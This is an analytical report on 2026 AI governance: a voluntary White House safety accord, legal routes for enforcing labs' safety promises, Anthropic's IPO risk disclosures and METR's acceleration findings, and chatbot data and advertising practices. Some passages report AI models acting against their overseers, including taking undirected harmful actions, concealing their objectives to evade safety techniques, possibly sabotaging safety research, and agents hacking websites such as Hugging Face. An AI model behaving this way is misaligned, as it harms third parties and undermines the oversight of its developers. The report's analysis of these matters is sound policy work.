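At that meeting, on 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the one-page text, which commits each company to four things:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from hacking other systems
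- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. None of this requires a company to delay a model, whatever the auditor finds.

The industry largely wrote the terms of its own pact to "self-police" AI development. Mark Zuckerberg discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner and then circulated a draft, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which retells a Semafor report. Stan's *'This is a start'* (2026) reported that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump promised the same day that the government would not limit AI development, according to the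 Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses a test of accountability that requires someone to be able to observe a company's conduct, demand reasons for it and impose consequences. The accord lets an auditor and a board committee observe and ask questions, but it gives nobody outside the company the power to impose consequences.

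The accord could still improve on current practice. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of twelve companies' frameworks had no provision for internal audit. At a meeting with US officials on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can at least check whether a company has named an auditor. By 31 January 2027, the signatories are to have minimum standards for internal controls and will aim to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

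The accord could also make caution cheaper for each company by holding its rivals to the same rules. Suppose a lab would lose $500 million in sales by delaying a model for a month, and another $1 billion because customers moved to a rival. If its rivals delayed too, it would lose only the $500 million. The accord reduces the competitive cost of audits in this way, since all six signatories have to pay for them, but it does nothing similar for delays, which cost far more.

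Audits could indirectly make delays more likely by showing companies how careful their rivals are. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor close to a highly capable model has contained the risk, it promises to match their safeguards and to delay until it does. Credible audits could supply some of that evidence. But under the accord, the auditors' reports go to each company's own board, and the company does not have to publish them or show them to competitors. The accord also leaves out Chinese developers, whose progress Amodei gives as a reason not to stop.

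Amodei has asked Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, according to Tech Trenches. The rule would directly address what labs lose by delaying. For now, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, but it exempts safety research and decides which work qualifies.

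## Can investors or regulators enforce a published safety promise?

A company that breaks a voluntary safety promise can face legal consequences if it misled investors or customers, or if a law requires it to follow its own framework. These rules mostly penalise a company for acting inconsistently with what it has said, but leave it largely free to change the promise before it acts.

### Three routes to court

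Suppose a lab states in its safety framework that outside experts test every new model before release to see whether it can help with biological weapons. The lab then releases a model that no outsider has tested.

An investor might sue under securities law. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 applies if the claim was also in the lab's registration statement. The investor must show that the document contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company is liable even for an honest mistake.

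If the claim appeared only on the lab's website, the investor would have to sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud. The rule also covers sales of shares in private companies such as OpenAI, but it requires more proof. The investor must show that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about it, that the investor relied on it, and that the falsehood caused a loss. A company that says nothing is usually not liable under this rule, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that the rule covers half-truths but not pure silence.

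Consumer-protection law forbids deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, and the FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A practice can be unfair even if the company promised nothing. Deception law fits promises about everyday use best, since many parents choose a chatbot because a company calls it safe for children, but few people choose one because the company tests it for biological-weapons risks.

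The third route is a law that makes the framework binding. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, defined as certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. They must also avoid false or misleading statements about those risks and about their own compliance. In the example, releasing the untested model would break the law even if no one had relied on the promise.

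| Route | What the claimant must show | Who can sue | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 | A material misstatement or omission in the registration statement | Buyers of the registered shares | Compensation for a fall below the offer price |
| Rule 10b-5 | A material falsehood, knowledge or recklessness, reliance and loss | Investors; the SEC, which need not prove reliance or loss | Compensation; penalties in SEC cases |
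| Deception | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers on something that matters to them | The FTC; state attorneys general under similar state laws | An order to stop; in many state cases, penalties |
| Unfairness | Substantial, unavoidable injury that benefits do not outweigh | The FTC; state attorneys general under similar state laws | An order to change the practice; in many state cases, penalties |
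| SB 53 | A breach of the company's own framework, or of the law's reporting and honesty rules | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |

Courts find it easier to judge a statement about present practice than a promise about the future. They can check "We test every model" against what the company was doing when it published the statement. A promise such as "We will pause if a model becomes too dangerous" is deceptive mainly if the company did not mean it at the time. Courts usually dismiss a slogan such as "safety is our priority" as too vague to rely on.

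Investors have nevertheless won money over safety claims. Massey Energy, a US coal company, told shareholders that safety came first and published favourable accident rates. An explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in April 2010, and its share price fell. A federal judge let the shareholders' case go ahead, and Massey's new owner settled it for $265 million. The case depended on a disaster that had already cost investors money.

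A misstatement could cost Anthropic far more under Section 11 than under SB 53. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 in its base offering. If a misstatement came to light and the shares fell to $60, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. But shareholders generally recover nothing under Section 11 while the shares trade above the offer price, and the law doesn't compensate people harmed by a model.

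### Catastrophe in a prospectus

Anthropic's S-1 lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. In the first, Anthropic admits that its models have already taken harmful actions that no user or third party directed.

Anthropic also told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warned that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. It also warned that, because the models increasingly do its safety research, a misaligned one could undermine that research or introduce flaws into the training of later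 models. Anthropic added that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

Anthropic wrote that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept no such limits, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Because of this disclosure, a shareholder who later sues over a delayed model will have trouble claiming not to have known of the risk.

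Anthropic gave investors a similar warning about politics. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company said its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas, but that it expected to keep speaking out.

thezvi finds the filing too mild. It mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, in his reading, because Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company. He also concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators by itself but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Its six-week postponement of pretraining, announced five weeks after the filing, went somewhat further than that.

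### The threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's most important safety disclosure to investors came in an amendment and concerned its threshold for AI-accelerated research, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress in which AI plays a substantial part. The company's public account of where it stood changed several times before the listing:

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report: the acceleration is below a factor of two |
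| 26 October | S-1: Anthropic may not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amendment: this has already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | The evaluator METR: progress has roughly doubled in speed, and the August report understated the acceleration |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2: this model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
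| 10 November | Second amendment: Anthropic has met the threshold |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the versions of the filing. The determination in the second amendment was based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, so the system card, which covers one current model, does not contradict it. The policy allows determinations based on expectations because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would act too late. But Anthropic did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

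By then, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had spent about eleven weeks reviewing internal data from Anthropic and interviewing its staff, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. It estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the change.

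The dispute over the August report is narrower than the word "understated" suggests. Anthropic also wrote a private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold.

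Zinner says most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' work, thought by early November that it had been (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). "Less than a factor of two" was therefore probably true in August, but it obscured how close and how uncertain the estimate was. METR had also made an earlier complaint in May, when METR (2026) found that the same section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

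Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's reason as protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the material was commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The concern about a roadmap is a real safety argument, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, since the same redaction protects both the public and the company's lead, and readers cannot tell which purpose a particular deletion served.

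However, METR's publishing terms have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review, although it made no redactions. For the November work, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

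### Do the warnings inform investors or protect the company?

Risk disclosures warn investors and also protect the company. Someone who buys shares can hardly claim to have been misled about a danger that the company described in detail, and courts treat a forecast more leniently when specific warnings accompany it. This gives companies a reason to list every danger they can think of, and a list that runs to 93 pages is hard for an investor to weigh.

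But a warning protects a company only if it is accurate. In 2018, Google discovered that a flaw had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue, because a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as hypothetical after it has happened. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. Cases like this would explain why Anthropic's first risk factor covers what its models have already done, and why the company added on 2 November that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration.

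The threshold disclosure is the clearest case in which securities law probably produced new safety information. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page that the company had determined it met the threshold. McCandlish had promised on 5 November to report within weeks on where the company stood, so the public would probably have learned of it anyway. But after making that determination, Anthropic would have taken a serious legal risk by omitting it from the document used to sell $81 billion of shares. The listing therefore seems to have brought the disclosure forward. SEC staff may also have asked for changes, since companies often revise their risk factors after staff comments, according to National Law Review. But METR's findings, published five days earlier, are an equally good explanation.

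OpenAI filed its S-1 confidentially, so the public cannot read what it has told the SEC about similar risks. If it lists in 2027, it will have to publish its risk factors, as Anthropic did.

Anthropic has also disclosed an estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, Mint reports, probably including rival labs that train models on Claude's answers. On the $33 billion it took in during the first nine months, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The figure is specific enough for an investor to estimate what stricter enforcement would cost and for a regulator to ask why the company has not cut those customers off.

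The warnings about extinction are much less informative. According to Nolan, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, but a statement that AI "could" pose such a risk doesn't convey a probability that high. Investors also have little use for these warnings. As thezvi remarks, Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Share prices can reflect lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, but not human extinction, because nobody would be left to trade.

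Investors can win damages only if they paid too much for their shares, which limits what they can enforce. If Anthropic had concealed a dangerous acceleration in its research, many investors would have seen the truth as good news about its products, so concealing it would have made the shares too cheap rather than too expensive. The website The State of AI argues that existential warnings used to be easy marketing for Anthropic and became a legal representation in the prospectus. That is correct, but Anthropic is liable to investors only for dangers that would lower the share price.

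### Consumer-protection cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

Consumer regulators can act without a fall in the share price. In June 2026, days after OpenAI announced its confidential filing, news emerged that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company. Stan reported that New York had subpoenaed documents on advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would engage constructively. A subpoena is a way to gather evidence and does not mean the states have found a violation.

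The FTC confirmed its own investigation on 30 September. It had been under way for months and covered other AI companies too, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Two weeks later the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and it planned to send more to third parties (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC has not announced any violation.

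Even a successful FTC case might cost the companies little at first. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main way of recovering consumers' money in court. The FTC normally obtains an order instead, which binds the company for years and could make a voluntary safety practice legally binding. A company that breaks the order can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, which add up quickly when millions of people use a product.

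The investigation also shows why companies worry about selective enforcement. The president appoints the FTC's leaders, and Anthropic, which is fighting the administration in court, listed the inquiry among its risks. There is no public evidence that the inquiry is retaliation. It also covers OpenAI, and both companies' models had recently hacked into websites, which would give any consumer agency a reason to investigate.

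Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported their central allegation, that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The attorneys general also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with, or failed to discourage, suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. State laws against such misrepresentation generally allow judges to order product changes, refunds and civil penalties.

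These suits directly test whether a safety claim is enforceable. The states will have to identify claims specific enough to mislead, and OpenAI can point to its warnings and parental controls. If the states win, the decision will mostly affect how companies describe and safeguard their consumer chatbots. It will have less effect on frameworks for catastrophic risk, which few ordinary users read.

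California's suit of 16 November instead alleges that OpenAI's inadequate safeguards made the break-in at Hugging Face foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Hugging Face was a victim rather than a customer who believed an advertisement, so the state is using unfair-competition and public-nuisance law. Unfair-competition law allows court-ordered changes and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total could be trivial or very large, depending on whether a judge counts the break-in as one violation or counts each agent that took part or each day without proper safeguards.

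All of these cases are at an early stage, and the California suit is less than three weeks old. OpenAI tightened its containment and introduced safety cases before California sued, so the suit cannot have caused those changes, although the investigations already under way may have encouraged them.

### SB 53 and its counterparts

California appears not to have brought a case under SB 53 so far. The law was written for this kind of company, but none of the reported claims over Hugging Face are based on it. The most likely reasons are the low penalty and the law's focus on catastrophic risk, since the break-in caused nothing close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

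A dispute in February 2026 shows how an SB 53 case might go. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its own framework required for models with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said those safeguards applied only if the model could also act independently for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Under SB 53, the case would depend on what OpenAI had meant by that wording rather than on whether the model was safe enough.

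Besides setting penalties, California's law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which the public may never hear about otherwise. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. An employee who sees the company ignoring its framework can prove it much more easily than an investor who reads the published version.

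Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, but they must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general could therefore seek an unredacted report in a dispute like the one over Anthropic's August estimate. A penalty for that estimate would still be unlikely, because it was probably true and the law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

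New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Union can impose far larger fines under its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, 3% would be about $1 billion, roughly twice what the company might lose from a month's delay to a model that raised its revenue by 10%. SB 53's $1 million penalty is about 1/500 of that loss.

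### Does liability lead companies to promise less?

Enforcement may encourage companies to make vague promises, which are harder to break. If a lab expects to be punished for missing a strict commitment but not for lacking one, its lawyers will advise it to write "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause". Published frameworks could then become more honest but protect the public less.

There is good evidence from other industries that companies disclose less when they can be penalized for what they say. In June 2024 Canada began to require companies to substantiate their environmental claims or risk large penalties. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil-sands producers, promptly removed almost all the content from its website and blamed the new law. Some of the deleted claims may have been misleading, in which case the law worked as intended. But the alliance also removed information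 that outsiders could have used to hold its members to their plans.

The evidence from AI is weaker. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause, which fits the theory. But the company gave competition as its reason, and the new conditions for pausing concern rivals rather than legal risk. SB 53 also allowed the change. It requires a company to publish a material revision and its reasons within 30 days, but does not forbid a weaker framework.

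Anthropic has also separated its legal duties from its voluntary commitments. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53, while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Anthropic now says in the policy that the document "may serve some regulatory requirements" but does not aim to be comprehensive. This lets the company set ambitious goals without making each one a legal duty, which could encourage bolder promises. However, California may not be able to enforce the promises the public knows best.

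*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not follow. This is persuasive if the company was never going to keep the promise, but less so if it might have, because employees and regulators can press a company to keep an ambitious public promise even if no court would enforce it.

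There is also evidence against the theory. GovAI counts eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks since Anthropic's first one, and SB 53 requires the largest companies to publish theirs. OpenAI published its new safety-case requirements in November 2026, when several states were already suing it. Anthropic's listing exposed it to shareholder suits over its public statements, and days later it announced a minimum six-week delay. Liability has not stopped either company from making new commitments, perhaps because customers, staff and lawmakers reward companies that make them.

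The history of online privacy suggests a way to reduce the incentive to avoid making promises. In the late 1990s the FTC began to pursue websites that broke their own privacy policies. Federal law did not require most sites to have a policy, so a site could protect itself by promising nothing. The agency later relied more on its power to act against unfair practices. It sued the hotel group Wyndham over weak security that had let hackers steal customers' payment data, and an appeals court confirmed in 2015 that the agency could treat such security as unfair. After that, a company could not escape responsibility simply by deleting its promises about security.

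California's suit over Hugging Face could have the same effect on AI safety. If the state can hold OpenAI liable for inadequate safeguards regardless of what the company promised in its framework, labs will gain much less by weakening the wording of theirs. If the court requires the state to prove a broken promise, cautious wording will remain one of a lab's easiest defences.

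## What do AI companies do with user data, and what pushes them to use more of it?

Privacy policies are also published promises, usually more specific than safety frameworks. Under these policies, most large AI companies store consumers' conversations and train new models on them unless the user opts out. Some also use the conversations to choose advertisements. Business customers get much stricter protection.

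### One conversation from start to finish

Suppose a tenant with a free ChatGPT account uploads a landlord's letter and asks whether the rent increase in it is legal. Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI collects the question, the letter and technical data such as the tenant's IP address, device and approximate location. If the tenant connects an address book, OpenAI also uploads information about contacts who have never used ChatGPT.

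OpenAI keeps the conversation until the tenant deletes it, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. If ChatGPT has also saved the letter in the account's file library, the letter stays there after the conversation is deleted. The tenant could instead use a temporary chat, which OpenAI does not train on but may keep for up to 30 days.

Software scans conversations for misuse, and people read some of them. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to read a conversation to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or improve its models. Users who opt out of training prevent only the last of these uses. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters they routinely saw information that identified users (King, Klyman and colleagues, *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, 2025).

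Unless the tenant has opted out, OpenAI may then train models on the question, the letter and ChatGPT's reply. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, but it gives no figure for how much remains. Even with names removed, an address and the details of the dispute could still identify the landlord.

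A user who has refused to let a company train on their conversations can still contribute one by accident, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all treat feedback as a separate permission. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, if a Claude user clicks the thumbs-up button, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

ChatGPT may also show an ad below its reply, perhaps for a removal company. When the tenant deletes the conversation, it disappears from the account at once. OpenAI then deletes it from its systems within 30 days, unless the company has to keep it for security or legal reasons or has already separated it from the account for training. The legal exception can be very broad. In 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted.

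### Why deletion does not reach a trained model

Training adjusts a model's numerical weights. No weight belongs to a single conversation, and each adjustment depends on the earlier ones.

A toy model with one weight shows why it is difficult to remove the effect of data from a trained model. Each time the model trains on a number, the weight moves halfway towards that number. If the weight starts at 0, training on 8 moves it to 4, and training on 2 then moves it to 3. Deleting the 8 from the company's records leaves the weight at 3, whereas a model trained only on the 2 would have ended at 1. The company cannot fix this by subtracting the first step of 4, which would give −1, because the 8 also changed the second step.

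A large model has billions of weights or more, and the only sure way to remove a conversation's influence from them is to retrain the model without that conversation, which costs far too much for each deletion request. Researchers have developed cheaper, approximate methods, but it is hard to prove that none of the influence remains.

One conversation usually changes a model very little. But models sometimes memorise text, and King and colleagues note that attackers have repeatedly bypassed the safeguards meant to stop models from revealing personal data. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that opting out of training does not affect models already trained or training runs in progress.

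### Terms for five chatbots

Google controls both storage and training with one setting, Keep Activity. When it is off, new chats do not appear in the user's activity or train Google's models, unless the user sends feedback, according to Google's notice as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Users who refuse training therefore also lose the saved record of new chats, while ChatGPT and Claude users can refuse training and still keep that record.

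Even with the setting off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and can keep those selected for human review for up to three years, according to Terms.Law (2026). It also still creates anonymised data from chats to improve its services (Google, 2026). BAA Atlas' *Does Google Gemini train on your data?* reports that Google does not use paying organisations' submissions to train models outside their own domain, or let human reviewers read them.

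The entries for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini describe 2026 terms, except Gemini's 18-month default, which King and colleagues recorded in 2025. The entries for Meta AI and Grok describe 2025 terms, which may have changed since.

| Chatbot | Training on consumer chats | How to refuse | Usual retention | Business customers | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | Data controls, privacy portal or temporary chats | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | No training by default | Ads on Free and Go plans in some countries; chats help select them |
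| Claude | The user chooses; Anthropic preset the switch to "on" for existing users in 2025 | Privacy settings or incognito chats | Until deletion, then up to 30 days; up to five years in training data if the user allows training | No training by default; zero data retention by agreement | None |
| Gemini | On by default | Turn off Keep Activity | 18 months by default; up to three years for reviewed chats | No training outside the customer's domain | Chats not used to select ads as of June 2026 |
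| Meta AI | On by default | No clear way in the US; an objection form in the EU | As long as Meta considers necessary | No training on prompts sent through its Llama API | Chats help select ads in most countries since December 2025 |
| Grok | On by default | Data controls or private chats | Until deletion, then up to 30 days | No training under its enterprise terms | Musk announced plans for ads in August 2025 |

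All five companies can keep some data longer for legal or security reasons. Anthropic, for instance, keeps conversations for up to two years if its systems flag them for misuse.

### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

Anthropic used to have the strictest rule of the large US developers on training on user conversations. In an older version of its *Privacy Policy*, it promised not to train on a conversation unless the user opted in or reported it, or Anthropic flagged it for a safety review.

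On 28 August 2025 Anthropic replaced this rule for its Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions on those accounts. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave two main reasons: the data would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and it would help the company detect harmful use without flagging harmless conversations. Anthropic also extended data retention from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training, to support model development and safety improvements.

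Existing users saw a pop-up with a large heading about updated terms and a prominent black "Accept" button. A switch for training on their data appeared below the button in smaller print, and Anthropic had already set it to "on", according to a TechCrunch article reproduced as aggregoctt's *Anthropic users face a new choice*. The article raised the concern that people would click "Accept" without noticing they were agreeing to share their data.

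This is a serious objection, because most people leave a default setting alone. If 80% of users kept the default and the rest changed it, a switch preset to "on" would end up on for 80% of users, and one preset to "off" would end up on for only 20%. Anthropic could have shown two equal buttons with neither selected.

Stanford University (2025) was less fair in calling Anthropic's change "quiet", because Anthropic notified existing users and eventually required them to choose whether to allow training on their chats before they could continue using Claude. OpenAI and Google were already training on consumer chats by default. Anthropic's new terms lowered its standard to roughly that of its rivals, but gave users a more visible choice.

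Anthropic kept both training and five-year retention despite public criticism. It moved the deadline from 28 September to 8 October and clarified some wording, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026). Five days after the policy change, it announced a $13 billion funding round, though no public evidence shows that investors had asked for users' data.

### What studies of privacy policies found

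King and colleagues at Stanford compared the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They chose these six because all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. They collected 28 documents, including privacy policies, linked notices and help pages, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They classified each passage by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked the work.

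The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is weaker because its privacy policy did not mention AI training, so they relied on a notice in its chatbot that Amazon might use conversations to improve its services, "including AI models".

The study also reports that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept some or all chats indefinitely. For OpenAI, this is partly because users can keep their chat history for as long as they like, which many would want. Meta's wording gave it much more freedom, since it could keep information for as long as it needed to provide its products or protect its interests.

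Companies also differed in how they handled sensitive information and children's data. Only Microsoft described removing specific details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. It also excluded signed-in users under 18 from training. Anthropic did not allow minors to use Claude. Google trained on chats from teenagers aged 13 and over only if they opted in. Meta's and OpenAI's policies did not describe treating teenagers' chats differently, so the researchers inferred that both companies probably trained on them by default.

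The terms were hard to find. Nearly every company put important details outside its main policy, and the team had to read six OpenAI documents to establish what happened to a ChatGPT conversation. King and colleagues recommend a federal privacy law, and they want companies to train on chats only if users opt in and to filter out personal information by default. Their method shows only what companies disclose, so a company that filters chats carefully but never mentions it would look worse than it is.

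*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the privacy policies of large language model providers were substantially longer, required college-level reading ability and remained highly vague. Companies edited them mainly in response to new products and regulators' actions. Regulators can therefore get companies to rewrite their policies, though the new text may only describe existing practices more fully.

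### Better models

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want users' conversations because real use improves their models. Conversations show what people ask for and where answers fail, which ordinary web pages rarely do. Coding sessions are especially useful because they can show whether a program eventually worked.

King and colleagues add a motive that the companies mention less, the shortage of new text. Developers have already collected most of the English text on the web, and more sites now block the software that collects it, so a developer's own users are one of the few large sources left. A company with more users also gets more data, which can help it attract still more users.

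AI companies do not publish how much training on users' chats improves their models, so outsiders cannot weigh the benefit against the loss of privacy. Before September 2025, Anthropic built competitive models while training on consumer chats only in limited cases, which suggests the data is useful but not essential. Competition is still a plausible reason for Anthropic's change of terms, because OpenAI and Google already had the advantage of training on consumer chats.

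### Advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the ads are meant to pay for the infrastructure behind the Free and Go plans, which is plausible given OpenAI's losses. By December, annualised advertising revenue had reached $3 billion, equal to about 9% of the revenue OpenAI expected for all of 2026.

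OpenAI selects ads based on the topic of the current conversation. If the user has ad personalisation on, it can also use past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to ads, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Advertisers may send OpenAI information about users' purchases, which helps it measure whether ads work. OpenAI says it does not show ads near conversations about health or politics, or to users it identifies as under 18.

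OpenAI promises not to give advertisers any conversations, and reports only totals such as views and clicks. But a law firm that pays to advertise beside conversations about eviction, for example, can still guess why someone who clicks its ad needs a lawyer.

Free users can avoid ads, but they then get fewer messages and lose some features, such as image generation. If they only turn off personalisation, OpenAI still uses the current conversation to choose ads. OpenAI also advertises itself on other websites. In 2026, askhoma's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*, a copy of a WIRED article, reported that OpenAI had turned on tracking for this advertising by default. OpenAI replied that it shares limited identifiers, such as cookie IDs, but no conversations.

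OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) requires consent for personalised ads, while Americans get them unless they turn them off. Stricter European law is the best explanation for the difference, since the company and product are the same. Europeans who decline still see ads based on the current topic, general location and device type, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*.

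Critics expect advertising to change ChatGPT over time. The New Republic (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in February 2026 over the ads and warned that the company risked copying social media's pursuit of engagement. The longer people use ChatGPT, the more ads OpenAI can show them and the more information it has for choosing those ads. In its advertising principles, OpenAI says it does not "optimize for time spent" and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

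Brockman's December memo makes the second promise harder to believe, because it made revenue OpenAI's main measure of success. The memo does not show that OpenAI has broken either promise. Regulators could check fairly easily whether OpenAI gave conversations to advertisers, but would find it much harder to prove that the company had put revenue ahead of trust.

### Free users as future business customers

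Anthropic has a different commercial use for consumers. Its S-1 calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like Claude at home persuade their employers to buy it. The New Republic compares this with Dropbox, Slack and Zoom, which also used free accounts to win business customers.

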